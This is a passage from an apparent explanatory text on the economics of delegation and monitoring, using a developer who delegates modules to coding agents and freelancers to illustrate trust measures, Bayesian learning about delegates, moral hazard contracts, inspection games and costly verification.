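Reviewers short of time seem to ration it roughly as the rule recommends. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, interviewed 24 developers at a large software company and surveyed 2,590. Of those who could compare, 56 percent found it harder to keep up with reviews than before AI-assisted coding, and 22 percent found it easier. When asked how they now allocate attention differently, 57 percent said they were more selective within a pull request, 40 percent sorted their queue by importance or by where they could add the most, and 36 percent adjusted their attention to the risk. These are self-reports, and the study did not measure whether the attention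 went to the right places.

Rationing monitoring requires some idea of which work is likely to be faulty, and AI has made that harder to judge. One developer told Newman and colleagues that he used to review code less rigorously if its author's code usually worked. Now that he can't tell how much of the code the author wrote or understood, he reviews every change as closely as he would an intern's. In the example with three modules, a developer who couldn't tell them apart would have to divide her time evenly, which would lower the value of the faults she catches from 43.6 to 35.0.

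Automated review doesn't appear to have removed the shortage. Developers who used AI for reviewing reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who didn't, perhaps because the busiest people were the most likely to try it. Among measures that didn't rely on AI reviewers alone, respondents most often said it helped to expect authors to review their own work before submitting it. This raises p before the reviewer starts and moves some of the checking to the author.

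### Monitoring costs as a measure of trust

If more trust calls for less monitoring, an observer might try to measure trust by how little someone monitors. *How much do you trust me?* (Loi, Ferrario and Viganò, 2023) develops this idea. It builds on the work of philosophers such as Annette Baier, who thought that trusting people involves supervising them less and letting them get on with their work.

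Their measure starts from what they call the stakes, the expected gain from relying on the delegate. In the notation used here, with p(m) for the probability of success when the delegator plans to spend m on monitoring,

S(m) = p(m)V − (1 − p(m))L

Trust must then satisfy two axioms. With the function p(m) fixed, more monitoring means less trust. With m fixed, higher stakes mean more trust, provided that the rise comes from the delegate's perceived reliability and not from a change in V or L. Loi and colleagues propose that each small increase in monitoring should lower trust, t, at the rate t^q/S(m), where q is a parameter that they estimate for each person. Trust is 1 when there is no monitoring. If q is 2, the solution is

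t = 1 / (1 + I(m))

where I(m) is the sum of 1/S over every level of monitoring from zero to m.

Their example is Claire, a chief executive whose team is working on a project that will gain $150,000 if it succeeds and lose $100,000 if it fails. She thinks the team has a 60 percent chance of success without monitoring, and she plans to spend $65,000 on monitoring, which raises the chance to 86 percent. By the formula, her trust is 55 percent of its maximum. She is confident of success, but much of that confidence comes from the monitoring.

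Separating confidence in the outcome from trust in the delegate is useful, and it guards against the same confusion as Azevedo's warning about masking. The trust percentage is harder to interpret. The example assumes that p(m) rises in a straight line, so that each dollar Claire spends on monitoring, up to $100,000, raises the project's expected value by one dollar. Her expected net gain is therefore $50,000 whether she spends nothing, $65,000 or $100,000, but her measured trust would be 100, 55 or 48 percent respectively, with the same beliefs about her team. The percentage also depends on q. If q were close to 1 instead of 2, her trust would be 43 percent, and the proposed way to find q is to ask Claire how much she would trust the team at low levels of monitoring.

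High stakes also make it harder to infer trust from monitoring. Suppose the developer's agent has a p of 0.9, and V and L rise from 100 to 1,000. She should spend three times as much on review, although her opinion of the agent hasn't changed. Someone who looked only at her spending would conclude that she trusted it less. But by the measure Loi and colleagues propose, with q at 2, her trust rises from 94 to 98 percent, because monitoring has grown more slowly than the stakes. Loi and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing only cases with the same V, L and circumstances. This is sensible, but it excludes many comparisons people would want to make, such as whether a hospital trusts its software more than a bank does.

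A bad delegate can also lead to little monitoring. Loi and colleagues describe someone who ignores or forgets corrections, so supervising him is a waste of money. The developer's customer, who can't write the module herself, could be in a similar position if the agent's code were so obscure that her λ was only 0.02. With a p of 0.7 and a catch worth 100 to her, she should delegate without checking, and the measure would put her trust at 100 percent even though the agent fails three times in ten. The philosophers accept this kind of result because they want to measure trust, not trustworthiness. An employer who used the measure to compare delegates would need to know that the delegate least worth correcting can get the highest score.

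Spending on monitoring can still be evidence about p if the observer knows the stakes and how productive the monitoring is. For a delegator who follows the spending formula and spends a positive amount,

1 − p = exp(λx) / (λW)

A developer spends 5.8 on reviewing a module, with λ at 0.2. If catching a failure is worth 160, she must think the agent fails about 10 percent of the time, but if it is worth 1,600, she must think the failure rate is about 1 percent.

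## Monitoring as a way to learn whom to trust

The spending formula includes only the benefit of catching faults on the current job. A review can also change the developer's opinion of the agent, which affects every later job. How much her opinion should change depends on how much evidence she already has.

### Two delegates with the same estimate

Suppose the developer puts p at 0.8 for two freelancers, one she has often worked with and one she barely knows. A *Beta distribution* can represent how uncertain she is about each success rate, using two numbers that work like counts of successes and failures. Her belief about the familiar freelancer is Beta(8, 2), which is equivalent to eight successes and two failures and has a mean of 8/10 = 0.8. Her belief about the newcomer is Beta(1.6, 0.4), which has the same mean but a fifth of the evidence. The numbers don't have to be whole because they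 can include her starting assumptions as well as jobs she has seen. Each new success adds 1 to the first number, and each new failure adds 1 to the second.

Assume for now that she reviews nothing but eventually finds out whether each job succeeded.

| | Familiar freelancer, Beta(8, 2) | Newcomer, Beta(1.6, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate now | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Estimate after one success | 0.82 | 0.87 |
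| Estimate after one failure | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Chance that the true success rate is above 0.85 | 40% | 58% |

For a single job the two are equally good, and neither reaches the threshold of 0.85 for plain delegation.

For a series of jobs, the newcomer is the better prospect. A trial is worth 10 less to her than writing the module herself. If it succeeds (probability 0.8), her estimate rises to 0.87, and delegating each later job is worth 3.3 more than doing it herself. If it fails, she goes back to writing her own modules and loses nothing further. The trial gains her an average of 0.8 × 3.3 = 2.7 per later job, so it takes about four later jobs to make up the initial loss. Three are enough if she keeps updating her estimate and stops delegating at the first failure, because further successes would raise the estimate to 0.90 and then 0.92.

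The familiar freelancer would need four successes in a row to pass the threshold, and the chance of that is 46 percent. If she monitored him until he either failed once or passed, it would cost her about 18 on average. If he passed, her estimate of his reliability would still be only 0.857.

These figures depend on the shape of the belief as well as its mean. Beta(1.6, 0.4) puts a lot of weight on success rates close to 1, so it suits a developer who thinks most newcomers are excellent and a few are poor. If she thought nearly all of them had success rates close to 0.8, a trial would be unlikely to change her choice.

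### Never delegating and never finding out

A developer who looks only at the current job will never run the trial. She writes every module herself and sees none of the newcomer's work, so her estimate of his success rate stays at 0.8. If he would succeed 95 percent of the time, she loses 20 on every job she does herself. An estimate that is too low can last indefinitely, whereas she tends to correct one that is too high because she delegates and sees the failures.

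*Why So Cynical?* tested whether this asymmetry makes people too distrustful. Participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in an economic game. They underestimated how trustworthy the strangers were, even when accurate estimates earned them money. Participants who received feedback on every stranger, including those they had refused to trust, were less cynical than participants who received feedback only on those they had trusted. The missing feedback seems to explain at least part of the error.

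Computer scientists treat the choice as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown odds. The gambler must divide his plays between the machine that has paid best so far and machines he knows less about. Oren (2023), in *Revisiting MAB based approaches to recursive delegation*, tested several bandit methods for choosing delegates. One of them, Thompson sampling, draws a random success rate from the belief about each candidate and picks the candidate with the highest draw. If the developer delegated only when the draw exceeded her threshold of 0.85, she would at first give the newcomer 58 percent of her jobs. If the familiar freelancer were the only candidate, she would at first give him 40 percent. The method ignores how many jobs remain, so she might try the newcomer on her last job, when she could no longer use what she learned.

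Oren also lets delegates pass a task on, which makes their records harder to interpret. Suppose A delegates to B, who gives the job to D, and D fails. A might then avoid B, even though B could give the next job to E, who is more capable. Oren's modified methods take into account who would end up doing the work. With Thompson sampling, this modification improved results in simulations with 10, 20 and 50 agents, but it made almost no difference in a network where agents had few delegates to choose from.

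### Reviews make trials cheaper

With reviews available again, the developer can gather evidence about either freelancer without sacrificing anything, because delegating with a review is worth 70.6 at a p of 0.8 and is already her best option for the current job. Only delegates with a p below 0.65, the lower threshold for monitored delegation, still risk never getting a chance.

Suppose her belief about another newcomer is Beta(1.2, 0.8), with a mean of 0.6. Using his code unread would leave her 50 worse off than writing the module herself, but delegating and reviewing would leave her only 3.8 worse off. If he succeeded, her estimate would rise to 0.73, and delegating and reviewing would then be worth 65.8. On average, the trial gains her about 3.5 on each later job, so one later job nearly makes up for the initial loss.

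This assumes that she still finds out eventually whether the module worked. If corrupted records could go unnoticed for years, the review might be the only evidence she gets. A clean review is weaker evidence than a success because she misses one fault in five, so it would raise her estimate to 0.69 instead of 0.73, and it would take about two later jobs to make up for the trial. To avoid masking, she should also base her estimate on his work as it was before she corrected it.

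### Evidence that goes out of date

Beta counts give a success from three years ago the same weight as one from last week, which is a mistake if the delegate may have changed. Azevedo lets old evidence expire. The estimate then settles at an average of the delegate's true success rate and the delegator's starting assumption, weighted respectively by the rates at which new evidence arrives and old evidence expires. Suppose those rates are 10 and 2, and the delegate's true success rate is 0.95. If the delegator starts from 0.5, her estimate settles at 0.875. If she starts from zero, as Azevedo does in his numerical examples, it settles at 0.79. Starting from zero would keep an excellent delegate below the developer's threshold permanently unless she collected evidence faster.

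A delegator who stops monitoring once she trusts someone won't notice if he gets worse. *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026) analyses a principal who watches for infractions while the risk switches at random between high and low. She can't see the risk directly. Catching an infraction proves that the risk is high, and monitoring without finding one lowers her estimate of the risk. If she doesn't monitor, her estimate drifts back to the long-run average.

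Suppose someone monitors only when the harm she expects at that moment exceeds the cost of monitoring. Che and colleagues find that if the rate of infractions is fixed, she does no better in the long run than if she ignored the data and relied on the average risk. If the average risk is too low to justify monitoring, she eventually stops, and then gets no data that could make her start again. If it is high enough, she cuts back only when monitoring and not monitoring are equally good, so cutting back gains her nothing.

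Under the best policy, she also takes into account what she learns from monitoring, so she continues at lower levels of risk. When her estimate of the risk falls to the point where she would otherwise stop, she monitors just enough to keep it there. For example, suppose the risk switches between low and high at a rate of 0.1 per week in either direction, and there is an average of one infraction per week when it is high. To keep her estimate at 25 percent while she finds no infractions, she has to monitor at about 27 percent of full intensity. Similarly, a developer whose agent receives unannounced updates should keep reviewing some of the agent's work even after a long run of good modules.

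### A simulated society of delegators

Burnett and colleagues treat learning as one of the main reasons to monitor. Their delegators choose among five strategies, and each delegate can work with high or low effort.

| Strategy | What the payment depends on | What the delegator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Simple delegation | Nothing (a flat payment) | The delegate's overall success rate |
| Delegation without monitoring | The outcome | The outcome, but not the effort behind it |
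| Delegation with monitoring | The effort she observes | The success rate at each level of effort |
| Delegation with a reputational incentive | The outcome, with the effect on reputation counted as part of the incentive | The outcome, but not the effort behind it |
| Abstaining | – | Nothing |

The delegator finds the best contract for each candidate under each strategy before she compares them.

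To decide whether monitoring is worthwhile, she imagines one good outcome and one bad outcome at a given level of effort. She updates her estimate for each, works through her decision again, and obtains two expected utilities for her next interaction, EU₊ and EU₋. With EU for the expected utility without this information,

value of monitoring = |EU − max(EU₊, EU₋)|

She doesn't monitor if the cost is higher than this value. The standard expected value of information instead weights the two results by their probabilities, P₊ and P₋:

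value of information = P₊EU₊ + P₋EU₋ − EU

where each EU is the value of the best option available at that point. For the first newcomer and one later job, EU is 60, EU₊ is 63.3 and EU₋ is 60, because after a failure the developer would write the module herself. The formula that Burnett and colleagues use gives 3.3 and the standard one gives 2.7.

One formula can also give information a positive value when the other gives it none. Suppose the developer's belief about a delegate is Beta(18, 2), with a mean of 0.9, and she can't review his work. Delegating to him is worth 70 now, 71.0 after a success and 61.4 after a failure. She would delegate in all three cases, so one more result can't affect her choice. The standard value of that result is therefore zero, but the other formula gives 1.0.

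The average of two numbers can't exceed the larger one, so for one later job the simulation's formula never gives less than the standard value. But Burnett and colleagues count only the next interaction, which understates the value of learning about a delegate who will stay for years. Over four later jobs, the standard value of trying the newcomer is 10.7, even without further updating.

Monitoring in their model reveals effort but doesn't fix any faults, so delegators must recover its whole cost from what they learn and from being able to pay for effort directly. The developer's review also catches faults, and at a p of 0.8 catching them is worth 25.6 on the current job alone, so what she learns is usually an extra benefit.

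The simulation ran for 500 steps with 500 delegates and 40 delegators. The agents worked in temporary groups of ten that broke up after five steps, and at every step each agent had a 1 percent chance of leaving and being replaced. Success was worth 12 to a delegator, failure −1 and abstaining 0, and monitoring subtracted 2. High effort took away 2 from a delegate and low effort 1, and he wanted a net gain of at least 1.

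Delegates came in five types, which differed in their results at each level of effort. The distributions imply that the best type succeeds about 75 percent of the time with low effort and almost always with high effort. Another type succeeds about 31 percent of the time with low effort but only 2 percent with high effort, because high effort makes its results more consistent, and they nearly always fall just short of the standard. A delegator who saw only outcomes could not tell that paying this type to try harder wasted money.

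| Strategies available, besides abstaining | Average gain per interaction |
|---|---|
| Simple delegation | About 1.8 |
| Delegation without monitoring | Near 0 |
| Delegation with or without monitoring | Rises to about 2.4 |
| The same, plus reputational incentives | About 3.6 |

The result near zero follows largely from the design. Delegators in that condition relied on estimates of success at each level of effort, which they could not form because they could never observe effort. The comparison between 1.8 and 2.4 is more informative about monitoring. It suggests that monitoring can be worth its cost even when it corrects nothing, although part of the gain may come from paying for observed effort. Adding reputational incentives improved the average by twice as much as adding monitoring had.

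Delegators preferred to monitor at first, then monitored less as they learned about their partners. They never stopped completely, because new agents kept arriving. Similarly, the principal in Che and colleagues' paper keeps monitoring because the risk changes.

Whether to try out strangers also depends on the delegator's alternative to delegating. A delegator who pays 3 for high effort should prefer unmonitored delegation to abstaining whenever p is above 4/13 (about 0.31), so she has good reason to give strangers a chance. A delegator who could do each task herself for a net gain of 4 would do better than every average in the table without delegating. She could still gain from finding the best delegates, who are worth almost 9 per task without monitoring, but she would give up more by trying out strangers.

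AI models also check a teammate's work less as they gain experience with that teammate. In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) had six language models play a series of puzzle games in teams of four. Checking a teammate's answer cost a coin, and acting on a wrong answer could eliminate the player. Chen compared each model with a version of itself that had no memory of earlier games. When a teammate was always right, four of the six models checked roughly 60 to 85 percent less with memory than without it. Claude Opus 4.6 made 1.3 checks per game with memory and 4.9 without, while Gemini 2.5 Flash made nearly as many with memory (5.7) as without (6.2).

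The models responded to the timing of failures as well as their number. With Beta counts, two failures lower the estimate by the same amount whether they come together or far apart. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 aimed 57 percent of its checks at the teammate who had failed when the two failures were consecutive, and only 24 percent when they were far apart. A delegator who thinks her partner may have changed should give more weight to recent failures, but the more recent failure was in the spread-out schedule, which drew the smaller share of checks. Chen ran only ten series for each model and pattern of failures, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

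### When close monitoring hides what a delegate is like

Burnett and colleagues' delegators watch strangers closely and monitor them less as trust grows. In *How often should you open the door?*, Ichino and Muehlheusser (2008) argue that too much monitoring at the start of a relationship can be a mistake even if it costs nothing. A delegate who knows he is always watched will behave well whether or not he is trustworthy, so the delegator doesn't learn how he would behave unwatched.

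In the working-paper version, Ichino and Muehlheusser (2003) model an employer who hires workers for a probation period. Good workers always make an effort. Bad workers dislike effort, and their disutility from it varies between 0 and 1. The employer checks each worker with probability q and fires anyone she finds shirking. After probation, she can no longer fire anyone. Every remaining worker then receives a fixed wage w > 1, and all the remaining bad workers shirk.

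During probation, a bad worker who shirks saves his cost of effort but loses the later wage w with probability q. He therefore shirks only if effort costs him more than qw. If q is at least 1/w, no bad worker shirks. The employer then sees only good behaviour and keeps all the bad workers, just as she would if she never checked.

If costs of effort are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a share 1 − qw of bad workers shirk, and the employer catches a share q(1 − qw) of all bad workers. She catches the most when she checks with probability q = 1/(2w). With a wage of 2, she should check a quarter of the time. Half the bad workers then shirk and she catches a quarter of those, or 12.5 percent of all bad workers. With a wage of 5, she should check a tenth of the time and catches only 5 percent. Bad workers are more careful during probation when the job is more valuable, so the employer learns less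 from it. Even the best policy misses most of them, so the model is as much a reason not to rely on probation as it is a reason to relax monitoring.

In the same model, a success under observation may be poor evidence that a worker is good. Suppose 80 percent of workers are good and w is 2. If the employer checks a quarter of the time, a worker who passes a check is good with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.89. If she checks all the time, everyone passes, and the probability stays at 0.8 no matter how many checks a worker passes. In that case, an employer who added 1 to her count of successes after every check would grow more confident without learning anything about the worker.

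People seem to trust others too much after seeing them behave well under monitoring. In the experiments in *How Monitoring Influences Trust* (Schweitzer, Ho and Zhang, 2018), one player could pass points to a partner. The points multiplied, and the partner decided how many to return. Partners behaved well when they knew in advance that the first player would see their decision, and exploited her when they knew she would not. The first players took the good behaviour as a sign of trustworthiness and trusted their partners too much in the unmonitored rounds.

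A 1958 experiment by Strickland found that people had more trust in the less closely monitored of two fictitious subordinates who did similar work. Schweitzer and colleagues point out that their own participants dealt with real partners for money. People may find it easier to discount a closely watched worker's behaviour when they can compare that worker with one who had more freedom.

### Which assumptions change the advice

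| | Burnett and colleagues | Ichino and Muehlheusser |
|---|---|---|
| What the delegator wants to learn | How often the delegate succeeds at each level of effort | Whether he makes an effort when he can get away with shirking |
| Outcomes without monitoring | She sees them | She learns nothing in time to act on it |
| Ending the relationship | Possible after any task | Free during probation, impossible afterwards |
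| Pay | Can depend on effort or outcome | Fixed |
| Early work | Worth as much as later work | Worth almost nothing |

Most of the disagreement comes from the first and fourth rows. Burnett and colleagues' delegator can stop monitoring and still use what she has learned, as long as paying by outcome keeps the delegate working as hard as he did under observation. An employer who pays a fixed wage can't keep a bad worker's effort up this way, so she can't learn from his good work under constant observation what he will do later.

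The third row determines how urgent the problem is. If the employer could fire people at any time and kept checking, a worker who behaved well at first and shirked later would only postpone his dismissal. The last row affects how much freedom she should give the worker. Ichino and Muehlheusser note that she should monitor more if work during probation is valuable, because shirking then does harm as well as showing her who shirks.

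The developer can openly review every early module from a coding agent whose faults come from a lack of skill, since being watched can't make the agent more capable. But a freelancer may cut corners when he thinks nobody will check, so she learns more about him by starting with small jobs, where failure would do little damage, and checking some of them without telling him which.

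## Delegates who respond to monitoring and incentives

If a freelancer cuts corners when nobody checks, his chance of success p depends on his effort, and his effort depends on what he stands to gain or lose. Say he succeeds on 95 percent of jobs when he is careful and 70 percent when he is careless. Careful work takes time and trouble worth 8 to him and careless work 3, so he saves 5 by shirking. The developer's delegation cost of 10 consists of 2 for instructions and a flat fee of 8. If she can't see how hard he works and uses the module without reading it, he will be careless, and delegating will be worth 30 to her instead of the 80 it would be worth if he were careful.

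Economists call this problem *moral hazard*. The developer can try to solve it by changing how she pays him, checking on him, or both.

### Paying for results

*Moral hazard and observability* (Holmstrom, 1979) analyses a model in which the outcome depends on the agent's effort and on luck, and the principal sees only the outcome. She looks for the best payment rule that satisfies two constraints. Under the *participation constraint*, the agent must expect to do at least as well by accepting the job as he could elsewhere. Under the *incentive constraint*, the effort she wants must be the effort he would choose for himself, given the payment rule.

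If the developer pays w₁ for a working module and w₀ for a faulty one, and the freelancer cares only about his average gain, the constraints for careful work are

participation: 0.95w₁ + 0.05w₀ − 8 ≥ 0

incentive: 0.95w₁ + 0.05w₀ − 8 ≥ 0.7w₁ + 0.3w₀ − 3

The incentive constraint simplifies to w₁ − w₀ ≥ 20. Care raises the freelancer's chance of success by 25 percentage points, so success must pay at least 20 more than failure for care to raise his expected pay by at least 5. The developer can satisfy both constraints by paying him 9 for a working module and charging him 11 for a faulty one. A careful freelancer then receives 8 on average, the same as before, and she gets careful work without checking anything.

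Harris and Raviv (1979) found that a principal gains nothing by monitoring a risk-neutral agent, because paying for results already solves the incentive problem. They also found no gain from monitoring when the outcome leaves no doubt about what the agent did. For example, if careful work never failed, a faulty module would prove that the freelancer who wrote it had shirked.

Both findings concern only incentives, so a review that catches faults in time to repair them can still be worthwhile. Paying for results also becomes expensive if the freelancer dislikes risk or has no money to lose. A cautious freelancer might want an extra 3 to accept a deal in which bad luck could cost him 11. If he can't pay a fine, the lowest possible w₀ is zero, so w₁ must be 20. His average pay is then 19 for work that costs him 8, so the developer pays an extra 11 per job because of the freelancer's *limited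 liability*.

She could instead check his work. Suppose a check costs 5 and reveals careless work 80 percent of the time, and he loses his flat fee of 8 if she catches him. She then has to check 78 percent of jobs to make carelessness unprofitable for him.

| How she gets careful work | Extra cost per job |
|---|---|
| Pay for results, if he is risk-neutral and can pay a fine | 0 |
| Pay for results, if he wants 3 to bear the risk | 3 |
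| Flat fee, forfeited if a check reveals carelessness | 3.9 |
| Pay for results, if he can't pay a fine | 11 |

With these numbers, she should check on his effort only if he has nothing to lose but his fee.

When the agent dislikes risk, the best contract usually also produces less effort. In Holmstrom's example, a repairman's effort determines how long a machine runs on average before it breaks down. If his employer could observe effort, she would pay a flat 0.25 and require an effort of 1. When she can observe only how long the machine runs, the best contract pays him about 0.06 if it breaks down at once and more the longer it runs. His effort falls by half, and a weighted sum of their welfare falls from 0.75 to 0.56.

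Holmstrom also shows that if care affects only the chance of an accident, not its size, and the insurer is risk-neutral, the insured person should pay a fixed deductible however large the loss. By the same reasoning, if the freelancer's care affects whether the module has a fault but not how much damage the fault does, he should lose the same amount whether the damage is small or large. Making him pay for the actual damage would expose him to more risk without making him more careful.

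### When an extra signal is worth using

The developer may be able to observe something besides the outcome, such as a log of the tests the freelancer ran. Holmstrom's main result says when such a signal can improve the contract. Let f(x, y; a) be the probability of outcome x together with signal y when the agent's effort is a. The signal is worthless if f can be split into two factors,

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) × h(x; a)

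because effort then appears only alongside x, and anyone who knows the outcome can learn nothing more about effort from the signal. If f can't be split this way, the signal is *informative*, and some contract that uses it makes both parties better off.

Paying an agent according to a signal that carries no information about effort, such as a coin toss, adds risk without changing the reward for effort. The principal could replace the variable part of the pay with a fixed amount that leaves the agent equally happy and costs no more. If the signal is informative, the principal can shift a little pay towards the outcomes that effort makes more likely while keeping the agent's average pay the same. For a small enough shift, the extra risk is negligible compared with the improvement in incentives, so even a very noisy signal has some value if it is free.

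A test log could be worth a lot to a developer who hires the freelancer with no money to lose. Suppose the log shows a full set of tests on 90 percent of careful jobs and 20 percent of careless ones, whether or not the module works. The developer pays 9.36 if the module works and the log is complete, and nothing otherwise. The freelancer then receives 8 on average for careful work. Careless work would bring him only 1.3 on average and cost him 3, so he is careful. The log saves the developer the whole 11.

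A review meant to correct faults has to happen before the module goes live, but she could read the log a month later, as long as she hadn't yet paid him.

Employers also benefit from signals about bad luck. Holmstrom adds a component that the repairman can't influence to the earlier example. If the employer can tell which component failed, she pays him more when it was the one outside his control. When the two components are equally reliable, this knowledge halves Holmstrom's measure of the cost of inducing a given effort. He also argues that farm workers should not bear the blame when a natural disaster destroys the crop. The developer could apply this to a module that failed because the customer supplied damaged records.

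VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* explains the benefit, which is that an agent demands a lower risk premium when his pay depends less on luck. The article notes that many real contracts ignore the informativeness principle. Bonuses for chief executives often take no account of how other firms in the industry did, so the head of an oil company can profit from a rise in the oil price. According to *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach*, researchers have used such omissions to test whether executive pay is efficient, because economists regard the principle as the most robust result about moral hazard.

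The theorem doesn't show how much a signal is worth, and Holmstrom warns that the value may be negligible. A developer who pays 5 for a check needs to know whether it improves the contract by more than 5. The theorem also allows pay to depend on the signal in any way, so an informative signal may be useless to a company that restricts itself to simple pay schemes. The proof assumes that the agent has a single best level of effort under the original contract, which Holmstrom says is hard to verify except in specific problems.

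### The inspection game

So far the developer has been able to commit to checks in advance. Often she can't, and she decides whether to inspect after the freelancer has finished. For simplicity, assume the module works whenever he does the job properly and fails whenever he shirks. Shirking still saves him g = 5. If she catches him, he loses F = 50 in pay and future business, none of which goes to her. As in the running example, her review costs 5 and catches a fault 80 percent of the time.

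| | He works | He shirks |
|---|---|---|
| She inspects | She gets 85, he gets 0 | She gets 13, he loses 35 on average |
| She doesn't inspect | She gets 90, he gets 0 | She loses 110, he gets 5 |

His payoffs are relative to doing the job properly for the agreed fee. No combination in the table is stable. If she always inspects, he works, so she would rather skip the inspection and save the 5. If she never inspects, he shirks, so she would rather inspect. The only equilibrium is for both to be unpredictable.

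If she inspects with probability q, shirking gains him g − qdF, which is zero when

q = g/(dF) = 5/40 = 1/8

If he shirks with probability z, an inspection gains her zdW − m, which is zero when

z = m/(dW) = 5/128 = 3.9 percent

So she inspects one module in eight and he shirks on about one job in 26. Delegating is worth 82.2 to her.

Each side's behaviour depends on the other's payoffs. A cheaper review makes the freelancer shirk less often but doesn't change how often the developer inspects. If his penalty doubles to 100, she inspects one module in 16 instead of one in eight. The drop in inspections offsets the heavier penalty, so he shirks just as often as before and she gains nothing.

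Now suppose a share h of freelancers are honest, meaning they do the job properly whether or not anyone checks. The developer can't tell who is honest.

| Share honest, h | She inspects | Dishonest freelancers shirk | Faulty modules | Value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 8 | 3.9% of the time | 3.9% | 82.2 |
| 50% | 1 in 8 | 7.8% of the time | 3.9% | 82.2 |
| 90% | 1 in 8 | 39% of the time | 3.9% | 82.2 |
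| 95% | 1 in 8 | 78% of the time | 3.9% | 82.2 |
| 97% | Never | Always | 3% | 84 |
| 98% | Never | Always | 2% | 86 |

When the dishonest share, 1 − h, is below 3.9 percent, inspecting isn't worth the 5 it costs even if every dishonest freelancer shirks, so she doesn't inspect and all the dishonest freelancers shirk. Above 3.9 percent, she inspects one module in eight, whatever h is. Raising the honest share from zero to 95 percent doesn't benefit her, because the remaining dishonest freelancers can shirk more often without provoking more inspections.

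Under the spending rule for delegates who don't react, by contrast, she reviews gradually less as p rises. The step in the table is partly due to the fixed depth of the review. If she can choose the depth, with the spending rule's detection formula and λ at 0.2, she spends nothing when fewer than 3.1 percent of freelancers are dishonest and 0.53 per module when more than 3.5 percent are. Between those two figures, her spending changes gradually. For a delegate who doesn't react and fails 10 percent of the time, she would spend 5.8.

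The freelancers' reaction to reviews also changes whom she should hire. Without reviews, a freelancer whose work always failed for lack of skill would be worth −110 to her. A population of capable but completely dishonest freelancers is worth 82.2, more than the 60 she gets by writing the module herself.

She would do better still if she could commit to inspecting slightly more than one module in eight. Every freelancer would then work, and delegating would be worth 89.4. Committing to inspections is worthwhile whenever more than about 0.3 percent of freelancers are dishonest, while inspecting without a commitment is worthwhile only above 3.9 percent. With the commitment, a larger penalty also benefits her, because she can keep everyone working with fewer inspections.

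If everyone works, she will never catch anyone shirking, so she will be tempted to stop inspecting, and the freelancers would then start shirking again. To keep herself inspecting, she could pay an outside reviewer in advance for a fixed number of inspections, or let a random draw that the freelancers can verify decide which modules she inspects.

### Large penalties and rare inspections

With commitment, the cost of deterrence is mq = mg/(dF), so multiplying the penalty by ten cuts the inspections needed to a tenth. The economist Gary Becker is known for applying this reasoning to crime. When catching offenders is expensive and fines are cheap to impose, the authorities can catch few people and fine them heavily. Holmstrom notes that if a check reveals effort exactly and penalties are unlimited, an arbitrarily small chance of a check is enough.

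The developer has little to gain by going that far. At a penalty of 50, inspections cost her 0.63 per job. Raising the penalty to 500 saves 0.56, and no further increase could save more than the remaining 0.06. The saving would be larger if each check cost far more than 5.

Large penalties are harmless to honest freelancers only if good work can never incur them. If an inspection wrongly condemns 10 percent of good work, the developer has to inspect with probability g/((d − f)F), which is 14.3 percent at a penalty of 50. A freelancer who does everything right then has a 1 in 70 chance of losing 50, an average loss of 0.71 per job. At a penalty of 5,000 his average loss is the same, but it comes from a 1 in 7,000 chance of losing 5,000, which would ruin him. Anyone who dislikes risk would demand much higher pay to accept the job.

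The freelancer's wealth also limits how large a penalty can be. If he can lose only his fee of 8, inspections must cover 78 percent of his jobs. Severe penalties can also encourage bigger offences, because a freelancer who will lose everything for skipping one test has no reason to run the others.

The developer can save on inspections without raising the penalty if she eventually learns which modules failed. Suppose, as before, that the freelancer's careful work fails 5 percent of the time and his careless work fails 30 percent, and that she investigates only the failures. If an investigation reveals carelessness 80 percent of the time, a penalty of 21 is enough to deter him. She would investigate one job in 20, at an average cost of 0.25. Holmstrom points out that conditional checks like this are common in practice, which suggests that the savings often outweigh the information lost.

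Rare inspections also leave most mistakes uncorrected. If even a careful freelancer fails 10 percent of the time, catching those faults is reason enough to review every module. A penalty of 6.25 is then enough to deter shirking, with no extra reviews. Deciding how rarely to inspect matters mainly when careful work is so reliable, or repair so difficult, that correcting mistakes wouldn't justify a review by itself.

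### Checking what a delegate reports

Sometimes only the delegate sees the result, and the delegator has to rely on his word. Suppose the freelancer sells the developer's module to other firms for 20, 60 or 100, each equally likely, and only he sees the revenue. An audit costs 5 and reveals the revenue. If the developer asked for a share and never audited, the freelancer would always report 20.

Suppose she wants 40 on average. She could demand two thirds of the revenue, but then she would have to audit reports of both 20 and 60, since a freelancer who had received 100 would gain by making either report. The audits would cost 3.3 on average. Or she could demand a fixed 50 and audit only if he says he can't pay, taking whatever he has. She would still receive 40 on average but would audit only a third of the time, at an average cost of 1.7. This second arrangement amounts to a loan. In his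 theory of costly verification, Robert Townsend used this kind of reasoning to explain why lenders ask for fixed repayments and investigate only defaults.

The developer must again commit to the audit beforehand, because a freelancer who expects an audit tells the truth, and the developer would then prefer to skip it and take the 20.

*Delegation with Costly Inspection* deals with an agent who searches among options and may lie about what he has found. The principal must choose one of n options. She knows how likely each value is for each option, but must pay to learn the actual value. The agent sees every value and has his own preferences, which she doesn't know. She can search on her own, choose an option without inspecting it, or pay a fee to consult the agent and then inspect as many options as she likes.

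For example, she might have 100 options, each with a 1 percent chance of being worth 100 and otherwise worth nothing, and each inspection might cost 1. Searching by herself gains her nothing on average, because an option's expected value equals the cost of inspecting it. Picking an option without inspecting it gains her 1 on average. If she consults the agent for free and inspects only the option he proposes, she gains 62.8 on average. He has no reason to propose a worthless option because her inspection would reveal it.

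Finding the best policy is computationally hard (NP-hard), so the paper looks for simple rules with a guarantee. When the agent's advice is free, its rule takes the better of two methods:

- inspect the single option the agent proposes and accept it if its value, less the cost of inspecting it, reaches a threshold announced beforehand;
- choose the option with the highest expected value without inspecting anything.

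Taking the better of the blind choice and the inspected proposal always achieves at least a third of what the best possible policy would achieve against the least helpful agent. Let A be the highest expected value of any option, and let B be the expected value, after paying for one inspection, of the best option if the principal already knew which one it was. The paper proves that no policy can guarantee more than A + B. The blind choice yields A, and the inspected proposal yields at least B/2. If M is the larger of these two yields, then A is at most M and B is at most 2M, so A + B is at most 3M.

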